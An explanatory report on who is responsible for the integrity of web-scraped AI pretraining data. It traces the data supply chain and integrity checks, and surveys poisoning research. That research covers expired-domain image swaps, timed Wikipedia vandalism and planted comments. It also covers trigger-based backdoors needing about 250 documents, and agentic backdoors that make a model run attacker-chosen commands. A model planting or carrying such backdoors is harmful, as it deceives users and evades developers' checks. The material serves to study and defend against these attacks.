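# Who is responsible for the integrity of the data that AI models are pretrained on

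## How web pages become training data, and who handles them

Large AI models learn most of what they know from text and images that other people put on the web. The company or institute that trains a model does not run the websites this material came from. Often a second organisation copied the pages, and a third cleaned the copies and published them as a dataset. If someone tampers with a page anywhere along that route, the model can pick up the effects, and it is not obvious who should have prevented it. Responsibility depends on who handles the data and on what each of them can see and change.

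Poisoning means placing or altering data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's computers, only to something the developer will collect. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in the user's question. Because the model otherwise behaves normally, ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor.

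### Why pretraining takes trillions of tokens

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of general data, called the corpus. Language models work on tokens, each typically a word or a piece of a word (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*). The model takes a stretch of text and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the token that actually came next a little more likely. This process repeats across the whole corpus. Later stages use far less data and teach the model things like following instructions.

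A common guideline is to train on 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) takes from earlier work on how to use a fixed amount of computing. Developers now go well above it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an unusually well documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes a model with 32 billion parameters trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 170 per parameter. Repeating a small, carefully checked collection can't replace new text, because the gains fall off quickly after a handful of repeats. So developers need new text in quantities that, in practice, only the web can supply.

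No one reads an entire pretraining corpus. The Olmo 3 corpus has 5.93 trillion tokens, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute without sleep more than thirty thousand years. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call checking each item by hand infeasible at this scale. They add that the field has tolerated unchecked data partly because neural networks cope very well with random errors. However, poisoned data is not random, and tiny amounts of it can be enough to affect a model.

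### The route of one comment

When a reader comments on an article on a newspaper's website, the reader can see the comment and perhaps edit it. The site owner can moderate or delete comments, close the comment section or rewrite the page. The owner can also use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone, and can recognise their visits in the server logs. Neither the reader nor the owner can see where a crawler's copy of the page goes afterwards. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether comments planted on web pages reach training data. The researchers detected comment systems on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they sampled from a crawl of late 2025.

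Common Crawl, a nonprofit with about 18 staff, usually does the copying. It has collected web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. It publishes a new crawl roughly once a month, and its archive for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages. The crawler gives priority to sites close to the core of the web's network of links. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it generally takes a random selection of a site's pages, so whether our article gets copied is partly luck. If it does, the reader's comment is normally copied too, because it is in the HTML, the code that the server sends to a browser. Graf and colleagues found that most advertisements are not copied.

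Common Crawl has the server's full response at one moment, but can't tell from it whether the page's text was different an hour earlier. It chooses what to visit and what to keep, and describes its raw files as "immutable once written".

Next, someone has to turn the HTML into plain text. Common Crawl offers a text version, but Penedo and colleagues found too many menus and too much boilerplate in it, and models trained on it did worse than models trained on text they had extracted themselves. Ai2 used an extraction program called Resiliparse and, where it could, reused text that Li and colleagues had already extracted with the same program. So the people who do this step may work for neither the crawler nor the developer. They can compare the raw page with the text, at least in samples, and their choice of program determines whether a block of comments is kept or removed.

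The crawled pages are then filtered and deduplicated. For Olmo 3, Ai2 began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. It used simple rules to remove pages that were too short, too repetitive, full of symbols, not in English or on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, which left 38.8 billion. Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, reduced that to 9.7 billion. Where several near-identical versions of a page existed, Ai2 kept the most recently crawled one, while Penedo and colleagues, building FineWeb, kept one at random. This matters for tampering because both teams used an automatic rule to choose between versions, without anyone checking which was authentic.

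Ai2 also scored every surviving page for quality, using a small classifier trained to tell helpful answers and chatbot conversations from ordinary web text. That score measures style and has little to do with whether a claim is true or who wrote it. Most of the filters also apply to a whole page, so whether the comment is kept depends largely on the article above it. Graf and colleagues estimate a chance of about 0.13% that someone could plant a comment on a page drawn at random from the crawl and have it last into the corpus.

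The remaining text becomes a public dataset, in this case Dolma 3. Its maintainer can search the text, change the filters, remove pages and release a new version, but cannot control copies that others have already downloaded. A platform such as Hugging Face hosts the files. Hugging Face also made FineWeb, so it both maintains and hosts that dataset.

Developers seldom train a model on a dataset without changing it first. Ai2 sorted its web pages into 480 groups, by 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, and trained many very small models on different blends to choose a mixture. At most a third of the web documents in the pool went into that mixture, while the amount of computer code roughly tripled through repetition. Other developers then make their own changes. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of experimental language models, uses the same Dolma 3 mixture but skips one deduplication step, because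 the dataset has passages marked for removal but no instructions for applying the marks. The omission affects 14.3% of the documents. Two groups can therefore both report training on Dolma 3 when they trained on measurably different text.

After training, the comment remains in the model only as small adjustments to billions of parameters. The developer can test the model's behavior and train it further, but cannot look up the comment in the model and delete it. Graf and colleagues point out that removing the effects of poisoned pretraining data may require retraining from scratch.

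The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, comes last. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that buys a chatbot to advise its doctors. The hospital can find out which model and version it is buying, watch for announced problems, restrict which outside sources the chatbot consults, and test it on difficult cases. It can rarely trace the training data, because most model vendors have in effect asked customers to trust them.

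### Stored copies and lists of addresses

Common Crawl publishes the pages it has copied. A dataset built from stored copies taken at a given time is a snapshot dataset (Carlini and colleagues call it "centralized"). Wikipedia's dumps are another example. Wikipedia forbids crawlers to scrape the live site and instead publishes the whole English encyclopedia twice a month, on a public schedule. Several programs copy the articles in parallel over most of a day, so two articles in the same dump may have been copied hours apart. Vandalism present when a page is copied stays in the dump even if an editor undoes it minutes later. Old dumps can also stay in use for years. The Wikipedia text in the corpus for Olmo 3, a model released in 2025, dates from March 2023.

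An index dataset is a list of web addresses, not copies of their contents, so each user must download the contents again. Carlini and colleagues call such datasets "distributed". The best-known examples come from LAION, a nonprofit research organisation whose LAION-5B pairs about five billion image addresses with captions found on the web. Maintainers publish lists because storing the images would cost too much, or because of privacy or copyright concerns. LAION's *Questions, answered* describes its datasets as "simply indexes to the internet". LAION downloaded the images once to measure how well each matched its caption, then discarded them.

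When a dataset lists image addresses and captions, developers download the images some time after the maintainer examined them. Meanwhile, whoever controls a website can replace an image without changing its address or caption in the list. Two developers who download the same dataset in different months may therefore get different images. With a snapshot, everyone who downloads a given release should receive the same files, even if something was wrong with the pages when the crawler copied them.

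A maintainer can still correct a list of links. After the Stanford Internet Observatory reported problems with LAION-5B, LAION (2024) removed known links to suspected child sexual abuse material and issued the revised dataset as Re-LAION-5B. But LAION acknowledges that it cannot act on past releases that circulate outside its control.

Index datasets also involve the person who writes the download tool. Carlini and colleagues bought expired web domains that still appeared in these lists and logged the requests for images. They found that 77% of the traffic carried a browser signature built into a single program, img2dataset by Romain Beaumont. Its default settings therefore strongly influence how a good part of the field collects images. According to its PyPI page, the program by default shrinks each image to 256 by 256 pixels and skips images whose websites send a "noai" notice. It also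 computes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the file does, but compares it with an earlier hash only if the user turns that check on.

### Names for the people involved

Sheh and Geappen divide the people who control data into four roles. Creators write, record or label it. Hosts store it and make it available. Aggregators define collections, without necessarily storing anything themselves. Users select collections and use them, for instance to train a model. The scheme suits web data because it separates jobs that used to go together. A researcher who once took photographs, labelled them and posted them on a university website was creator, host and aggregator at once, so it was clear whom to ask about a bad label. With web-scale data, different parties hold these roles, and hosts and creators may not know that their data has been included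 in a collection. The table shows the four roles alongside the terms used from here on, with the newspaper comment and a photograph listed by LAION as examples.

| Term used here | Role in Sheh and Geappen | The comment | The photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data creator | Data creator | The reader | The photographer and the caption's writer |
| Data host | Data host | The newspaper's site, then whoever stores the copies | The website that serves the image |
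| Dataset maintainer | Data aggregator | Common Crawl, then Ai2 | LAION |
| Writer of the download tool | Program developer | Usually of little importance | Beaumont |
| Developer | Data user and model creator | Ai2 | Whoever trains an image model |
| Deployer | Model user | A hospital with a chatbot | A company with an image generator |

Ai2 appears twice in the comment's column. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, find that organisations frequently hold several roles at once, and they warn that responsibility becomes fragmented when many organisations build a system jointly. Several parties can also hold the same role in succession. The scientific papers from arXiv in the Olmo 3 corpus came from a dataset called Proof-Pile-2, whose makers had taken them from another dataset, RedPajama, so each maintainer relied on the one before.

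### How much comes through one organisation

Open corpora depend heavily on Common Crawl, which supplied 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in FineWeb and the DCLM pool, the 240-trillion-token collection that Li and colleagues released. Its share of the tokens used in training is somewhat lower than its share of documents because Ai2 used other sources more intensively. Common Crawl accounts for 76.1% of the tokens in the final Olmo 3 mixture, or nearly 79% including a set of mathematical pages also selected from Common Crawl. These corpora remain in use, and some are still growing. FineWeb had 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and now has more than 18.5 trillion, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026).

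Outsiders know very little about the corpora of the leading commercial developers. For most of the models that people use every day, they cannot list the hosts and maintainers responsible for the data's care. Penedo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers often guard their methods of selecting data as trade secrets, and that even popular models with downloadable parameters, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, were released without their pretraining data. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers. Older models give some indication of likely sources. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study that found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered Common Crawl data. Cen and colleagues have since assembled more than 13,000 public documents on who supplies whom in the AI industry, but they caution that such documents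 omit private deals.

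## What it means for a dataset to be intact

A dataset is intact if its contents are the same as when someone with authority over it finalized them. Security engineers call this property integrity. In its glossary of security terms, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *data integrity* as the property that nobody has altered the data without authority "since it was created, transmitted, or stored".

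Whether data is intact can depend on which of those three starting points we use. A vandalised Wikipedia article that ends up in a dump hasn't changed since Wikipedia stored it there, but it has changed since its honest contributors wrote it. To apply the definition, we have to say which state of the data counts as the reference, who set it and when.

A dataset has integrity relative to a version that a particular party fixed at a particular time if it matches that version exactly. When that party authorises a change, it replaces the reference version with a new one, and later copies have to match the new version. Saying that a dataset "has integrity" is therefore incomplete without naming the party and the time.

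It isn't always obvious who A should be. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines a data owner as the organisation with final authority over the information. For a photograph in an index dataset, A could be the website's owner, who has authority over the photograph, or the dataset maintainer, who has authority only over the list. Someone who buys an expired domain, as Carlini and colleagues did, becomes its rightful owner and can serve whatever they like from the old addresses. If the buyer swaps a photograph, the website's owner has authorised the change, but the photograph is no longer the one the maintainer examined. One definition in a glossary from ATIS, a telecommunications standards body, allows for this by making integrity "relative to some subject population and to some agreed degree of security".

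### What integrity leaves out

Shirey defines data integrity as whether the values in the data have stayed the same. This definition doesn't cover whether the information is true or whether its source is trustworthy.

Authenticity means that the data comes from whoever it is supposed to come from. It depends on integrity because, as Shirey points out, nobody can verify the origin of data that someone has altered. Integrity doesn't depend on authenticity, however. An exact copy of an anonymous comment is intact even though it has no named author to confirm.

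Accuracy means the information is true, so a perfect copy of a false claim is intact but inaccurate. Shirey lists the term "correctness integrity" for the accuracy of the underlying information, but warns writers not to use it without a definition because it is neither well known nor precise.

Quality is whether data suits a purpose, which is separate from whether the data is intact. Ai2's quality classifier might score a well-written page that someone had tampered with above a clumsy page that nobody had touched. Lawful acquisition is also separate, because a pirated book can match the publisher's file byte for byte.

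Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people did to it. Sheh and Geappen compare it to the batch numbers on processed food, which let a manufacturer trace a contaminated ingredient to its supplier, who can then warn everyone else who received the same batch. But a batch number doesn't make the food clean. Similarly, a complete record may document that someone altered the data, and a file with no record may be untouched, although that would be hard to show.

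### How a hash check works

A developer can compare a file with its reference state using only a cryptographic hash of the original, without a second copy of the file. SHA-256, the hash function that Carlini and colleagues recommend for datasets, pads the file and cuts it into blocks of 64 bytes. It keeps a running value of 256 bits and mixes each block into that value in 64 rounds of simple operations. The value left after the last block is the hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always produces the same hash, and even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different one.

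| Text | First 16 characters of its SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb307d78094 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | ef537f25c895bfa7 |

Suppose a maintainer publishes the hash of the sentence without a full stop. A developer downloads the sentence and computes its hash. If the sentence is unchanged, the hash begins with d7a8 and matches the published one, so the check passes. If someone has added a full stop, the hash begins with ef53 and the check fails. The developer knows that the text is different, but can't tell from the hashes what changed or how much.

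Simpler checks can also find errors, but an attacker can get around them. Shirey gives the example of a single parity bit, which records whether the number of ones in the data is odd or even. It catches a change to one bit but misses a change to two. A SHA-256 hash has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and there is no publicly known practical way to make a different file with the same hash as an existing one. So for practical purposes, a match proves that the developer has exactly the file that someone hashed earlier.

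A matching hash doesn't prove anything about what happened to a file before the hash was computed. NIST's *Integrity authentication* entry covers only changes made after someone created the authentication code or signature. If the file was already wrong by then, a match shows only that the wrong file hasn't changed since. Shirey notes that an integrity service can detect and report changes but can't prevent them.

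The developer also needs the right hash. An attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash can make the check pass, so Carlini and colleagues have to assume that the maintainer is honest and that nobody has tampered with the list. A digital signature can help show who published the list, but signatures rely on other cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Many signatures and secure connections rely on those methods, but SHA-256 uses neither. Based on what is public so far, I would worry more about verifying who published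 a list of hashes than about the hashes themselves.

A developer learns less from a failed hash check than from a match. Carlini and colleagues compared images from a 2018 download of a captioned image dataset with those at the same addresses in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often re-encode, crop or resize images, or upload sharper versions, all of which change the hash. A developer who insisted on exact matches would have kept only a third of the dataset, with no reason to think that most of the rejected images were malicious. The developer could keep more of them by using perceptual hashes, which are designed to stay the same when an image changes slightly, but Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can craft a poisoned image to fool a perceptual hash.

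Web pages are even harder to check because many contain a date, an advertisement or a code that changes on every visit. Two downloads made a minute apart can therefore have different hashes even if nobody has tampered with the page. Hashing only the extracted text avoids some of these differences, but then everyone has to use the same extraction program. The reference state therefore has to specify whether to compare the raw file, the extracted text or something else.

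### One page of cooking advice, changed six ways

Suppose a cook publishes a page on her own website, under her name, that tells readers to roast chicken until the thickest part reaches 74°C. A crawler copies the page at noon on 1 March, and a dataset maintainer records the hash of that copy. In April, a developer downloads the page again and checks it against the hash. In versions of this example where the advice is wrong, the page says 54°C, which is too low to be safe.

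The table has two columns for integrity because the data could plausibly be compared with either the version the cook approved or the copy the crawler made.

| What happens | Matches what the cook approved? | Matches the noon copy? | Authentic? | Accurate? | Does the hash check fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes the temperature after collection | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| An intruder changes it an hour before collection, and it stays changed | No | Yes | No | No | No |
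| The cook gets it wrong from the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The cook's web host re-encodes the page with her permission, leaving the words alone | Yes | In wording, but not in bytes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The cook serves 54°C to crawlers and 74°C to people | She approved both versions | Yes, if the developer's tool gets the crawler version | Yes | No | No, if the tool gets the crawler version |
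| The maintainer lawfully removes the page at the cook's request | No page left to compare | No, but the dataset matches its new release | No page left to judge | No page left to judge | Yes against the old release, no against the new one |

In four of these cases the developer receives the wrong temperature, and the hash check catches only one of them. The page also fails the check when the host re-encodes it or the maintainer removes it, although neither change is an attack. The cases are invented, so the proportions don't mean anything, but they show that a hash check and a check for bad advice detect different things.

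Suppose the cook discovers the change made an hour before collection and restores the correct temperature that afternoon. The maintainer has already hashed the altered version, so a developer who downloads the corrected page in April will find that it fails the check. The maintainer's stored copy will pass, even though it contains the dangerous advice.

When the cook serves one version of her page to crawlers and another to people, it isn't clear which should be the reference, because she has authority over the page and approved both. Comparing the crawler's copy with what an ordinary browser receives could reveal the difference, but comparing two crawler copies wouldn't. If the developer's download tool happens to receive the version meant for people, the hash check fails and the developer throws away the correct advice.

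The reference needs a date because pages can be removed between releases. A developer who still has the old release can check it against the old hashes and correctly find that everything matches, even though it contains the page that the cook wanted removed. Comparing the same copy with the new release would show that it is out of date.

### When there is no reference to check against

Checking the integrity of a published file is a fairly ordinary technical task, because the maintainer can freeze its contents and publish a hash for others to check their copies against. Most website owners don't publish hashes or sign approved versions of their pages, and they can rewrite them at any time. The crawler's copy is therefore often the first fixed version that anyone else can check. If someone tampered with a page before it was crawled, its owner may still consider its integrity violated, but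 the developer can't tell from the copy.

Wikipedia is a partial exception because it keeps past versions of its articles and its editors undo vandalism. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia could delay each snapshot and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. The corrected text would be a better reference state, but someone would still have to decide which moderators to trust, and the moderators would have to decide which edits were wrong.

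So part of what people call data integrity is a judgment about which sources to believe. A developer can't make that judgment by checking hashes, and the right answer may depend on what they want the model to learn. Sheh and Geappen suggest that a dataset whose creators are unknown may be an acceptable risk for teaching a model to understand ordinary language, but unsuitable for specialised terms or critical tasks. The cook's page could be good material for learning English grammar even with the wrong temperature in it, but I wouldn't want it in the training data for a kitchen safety assistant.

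### Other meanings of the word

Security engineers sometimes use "integrity" in a broader sense. NIST's entry for the term collects about two dozen definitions from different publications. Many are about unauthorised changes, but the one in US federal information security law also includes authenticity and non-repudiation (someone can't later deny having sent or approved the information). Another refers to preserving the "original quality and accuracy" of data. For satellite navigation and similar services, integrity measures how far users can trust the information to be correct.

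Integrity often has a broader meaning in data governance, the management of an organisation's data. Sinclair's *Integrity* entry, from a college's information technology policies, covers whether information is reliable, accurate, complete and current. ATIS's *data integrity* entry covers both whether data is unchanged from its source and whether it meets an expectation of quality. IEEE's *Data Integrity*, from the engineering association, likewise combines the correctness of stored values with assurance that they stay the same. By these standards, the cook's original mistake is an integrity problem even though nobody tampered with her page.

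This broader use makes sense for a hospital or a bank, which needs its records to be right and usually has staff who can correct them. The storage industry instead distinguishes changes by their cause. SNIA's *data integrity* entry has one definition for unauthorised changes, under data security, and another for unintended changes, under data management. A hash check will detect damage to a file whether an attacker or a failing disk caused it.

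NIST's terminology for attacks on machine learning adds a meaning of "integrity" that applies to the AI system, not the data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines an integrity violation as forcing a system to misperform against its intended objectives and produce outputs that serve the attacker's. An attacker can do this by poisoning the training data, or by manipulating the inputs to a finished model without touching the training data. If someone poisons the data just to make a system unusable, the publication classes the attack as an availability breakdown. It also uses "integrity check" in the file sense, where a provider publishes hashes and a downloader verifies them.

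From here on, integrity means that data matches a stated reference state, set by a party with the authority to set it. It is separate from accuracy and authenticity, and from trustworthiness, meaning whether a source deserves belief. A dataset maintainer who promises integrity is promising that the data has not changed since the reference was set. Someone else may still be responsible for what a source page said before then.

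## The assumptions that make scraped data seem safe, and how they hold up

Developers train models on web pages that they can't check against a reference copy, trusting that some part of the process will keep tampered pages out or make them harmless. That trust rests on six assumptions. Researchers have tested each of them, but mostly on small models that they trained themselves, which limits how far the results apply to the models people use every day.

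### A page still holds what it held when the maintainer listed it

Anyone who downloads an index dataset relies on this assumption, and it often fails without any malicious intent. Carlini and colleagues downloaded the images listed in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, nine months after its release. By then, 183 million of its roughly 400 million images had changed at least slightly, and three quarters of the listed websites hosted at least one changed image.

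To make a harmful change, an attacker needs control of the address. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and every image address on that domain. The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. The share of images on expired domains ranged from 0.29% in the English part of LAION-5B to 6.48% in PubFig, a 2010 collection of photographs of well-known people.

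Older datasets are more exposed, but new ones aren't safe either. COYO-700M, another list of images and captions, took nearly a year to collect. On the day it was released, someone with $1,000 could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images.

At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of any of the ten datasets cost less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. To test whether so few could affect a model, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset, left the captions unchanged, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. In 60% of trials, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label the researchers wanted. They also made a safety filter flag a harmless picture as sexual more than 90% of the time. The 1,000 images needed suitable captions, and the researchers allowed $1,000 for the domains, so $60 would not cover this particular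 attack.

A swapped image harms only people who download it after the swap. To count these later downloads, the researchers used the request logs from the expired domains they had bought, six for each dataset. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the listed images on those domains, including some from all six, and if at least half of its requests were for that dataset. Even so, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months. Their server returned an error for every request, so nobody received a poisoned image.

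Snapshot datasets avoid most of this problem. Strict hash checks can protect an index dataset, but they also reject many harmless images. Maintainers of six datasets added hashes after the researchers warned them.

### People correct shared sources before anyone copies them

Wikipedia is the best case for this assumption. To measure how quickly its editors undo vandalism, Carlini and colleagues examined 18 months of edits to the English edition, identifying reversions by phrases in the editors' comments. About half of the reversions came within five minutes, roughly a third took more than an hour, and about 90% came within a day.

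Those figures would be reassuring if vandals acted at random, because a bad edit would rarely be live when the article was copied. But the dumps follow a public schedule and copy articles in a fixed order, and the researchers found they could predict to within about an hour when a given article would be copied. Someone could therefore time a false edit so that it is copied before editors remove it.

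Carlini and colleagues combined the two measurements and estimated that a well-timed attacker could have got bad edits into 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves. The estimate is conservative about timing, but it doesn't account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing or its blocks on abusive accounts, which would probably keep a real attacker well below that share. Among 35 other language editions, the equivalent figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Developers of models for those languages tend to depend more heavily on Wikipedia, which makes them more exposed to such an attack.

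The effect on a whole corpus depends on how much of it is Wikipedia. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) calculates this for the data behind the first OLMo models, 4.3% of which came from Wikipedia. An attacker who reached 6.5% of the Wikipedia data could control up to about 0.27% of the corpus. In Dolma 3, the corpus for Olmo 3, Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of documents, so the same 6.5% would be about 0.004% of documents.

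The rest of the web has no equivalent of Wikipedia's editors. A newspaper may moderate its comments well, badly or not at all, and Common Crawl has no way of knowing which. In a large sample of crawled pages with comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that about 23% accepted comments from people without an account. Most of those pages aren't corrected on a predictable schedule, so a crawl can't be timed to follow the corrections.

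### Volume dilutes bad data

Random errors tend to cancel out, so a few bad pages seem unlikely to matter among billions of good ones. Researchers used to encourage this view by measuring poison as a percentage of the corpus. If an attacker needs 0.1% of the tokens, poisoning a trillion-token corpus would take a billion tokens, and models would become safer as their corpora grow.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and ran every combination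 three times, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents contained a simple backdoor, designed to make the model produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase.

With 250 documents the backdoor worked at every size. With 100 it didn't work. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the extra text gave it no protection. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the 13-billion-parameter model the sum is:

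250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

For the 600-million-parameter model, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens. The share fell by a factor of about 20, but the result stayed the same. This is probably because the trigger almost never occurs in clean text, so adding more clean text doesn't counteract the poison. Larger models also need fewer examples to learn a pattern.

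The researchers then took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Further training on clean text alone slowly weakened the backdoor, at a pace that varied with how they had spread the poisoned examples. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) similarly finds that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on how far training has progressed as well as on the model's size.

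The figure of 250 documents may not apply to every attack or model. Producing gibberish and switching to German are easy behaviors to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Their longest training runs used about 40 tokens per parameter, while Ai2 trained the largest Olmo 3 model on roughly 170. In a corpus of 5.5 trillion tokens, 250 documents would make up less than 0.00001% of the text, but it is an extrapolation to assume they would still be enough.

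Harder behaviours seem to need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a model that operates a computer by typing commands. The trigger was supposed to make the model run a command chosen by the attacker. With 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens, the finished model did so on only 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 tries at each. With 200 times as much poison, the figure was 20%. These numbers are rough, because each comes from a single run and a dose between the two gave 0.8%. The models had also gone through the later stages of training, so it would be unfair to compare these results directly with the 250 documents.

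False information is different again, because a corpus usually contains true statements on the same subject that could outweigh it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in a copy of The Pile, a popular text dataset, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. The researchers, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, said that in one version of the experiment, 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which cost $5 to generate, raised harmful content by 4.8%. True statements elsewhere in the dataset may have kept that effect modest, but they didn't eliminate it.

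### Filters remove bad data

Filters remove most of what a crawler collects, but developers built them to find dull, garbled or repetitive pages, and a tampered page need not be any of those. Graf and colleagues tested how often a planted comment would get through the tools used for Dolma 3. They simulated the planting on stored copies of pages to avoid spamming real websites.

| Stage | Share that gets through |
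|---|---|
| The crawled page has a comment system | 3.4% |
| The comment survives the conversion from HTML to text | 71.9% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| The page passes the checks for English | 40.4% |
| The page scores high enough for quality | 47.1% |

The last three stages multiply to about 5.5%. The whole chain is then 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, which gives the overall estimate of 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, someone would have to try roughly 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013) drawn at random from the crawl.

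That number overstates the work, because most of those pages have no comment section and the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. But the 3.4% covers every page where the researchers detected a comment system, including those that require an account. If only forms open to anyone count, the chance per page drops to about 0.03%, and the attacker would have to try more than 800,000 pages to find enough of them. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could handle up to a million pages.

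The planted comments averaged under 40 words, while the poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens and were largely gibberish, so getting 250 comments into a corpus might not produce the same backdoor. The inclusion estimate also comes from one set of filters, and a commercial developer with its own crawler may use stricter ones.

The filters removed pages with planted comments at about the same rate as pages with original ones, which is more informative than the final percentage. Pages with their original comments passed the last three stages 7.2% of the time, against 5.5% for pages with planted ones, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. They also had a language model rewrite the comments over several rounds to help more of them pass, but the rate barely improved. Both results make sense if passing depends on the article above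 the comment. An attacker can do little to improve the odds, but the filters aren't detecting the attack either.

Advertisements, by contrast, hardly ever end up in scraped data, even though an outsider can pay to put one on thousands of websites. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's files and found no text advertisements. Most slots were empty because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run them. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the advertisements appeared inside separate frames that a text extractor can't read. Web developers designed those frames to keep advertisers' code away from the rest of the page, so the protection they give training data is a side effect. The little text the researchers could extract came from the advertising platform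 or from stray code.

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. This protects fairly well against strange strings but poorly against fluent falsehoods. Graf and colleagues tested it on pages carrying different kinds of poison. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, and a trigger string attached to a harmful exchange survived in 6.7%, but a plain claim that one company's product is better than another's survived in 65.3%.

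Zhang and colleagues had made the same argument about ordinary filters. A filter for improbable text might catch gibberish, and one for toxic language might catch some harmful dialogues, but a biased product recommendation in good English looks like the rest of the web. Developers also apply filters unevenly. For example, the makers of the first OLMo models didn't filter Wikipedia for toxicity.

If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, a filter has to be nearly perfect. One that catches three quarters of 1,000 poisoned documents still leaves 250.

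### Later training removes what the filters miss

After pretraining, developers train a model on example conversations, a step called instruction tuning. They often then train it on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. They choose this material much more carefully than web text, and training on it sometimes, but not always, overwrites anything harmful the model learned earlier.

Zhang and colleagues trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison, and then put them through clean versions of both steps. They tried four planted behaviours:

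- Producing gibberish after a trigger. This survived, and in some models the trigger worked every time. It still survived with a hundredth of the poison.
- Repeating a private prompt after a trigger. This survived too, and the larger models leaked more.
- Preferring one product to another, or a false fact to a true one, with no trigger. This survived as a consistent bias.
- Obeying harmful requests after a trigger. This did not measurably survive. The poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made them incoherent.

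It is somewhat reassuring that the last behaviour failed, because safety training directly targets it. Earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues on "sleeper agents" found that safety training failed to remove a planted behaviour, but they had planted it by fine-tuning a model that was already pretrained. Zhang and colleagues suggest a less reassuring explanation, which is that their models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour properly. They had trained the models on only about 5% of the data available for the full OLMo run.

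Graf and colleagues looked at product preferences again, with models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a completion favouring, say, Boeing over Airbus than to the same completion with the names swapped. A clean model did this a little over half the time. Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data raised that figure by 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of that shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. These results suggest that later training removes more of the poison's effect in larger models.

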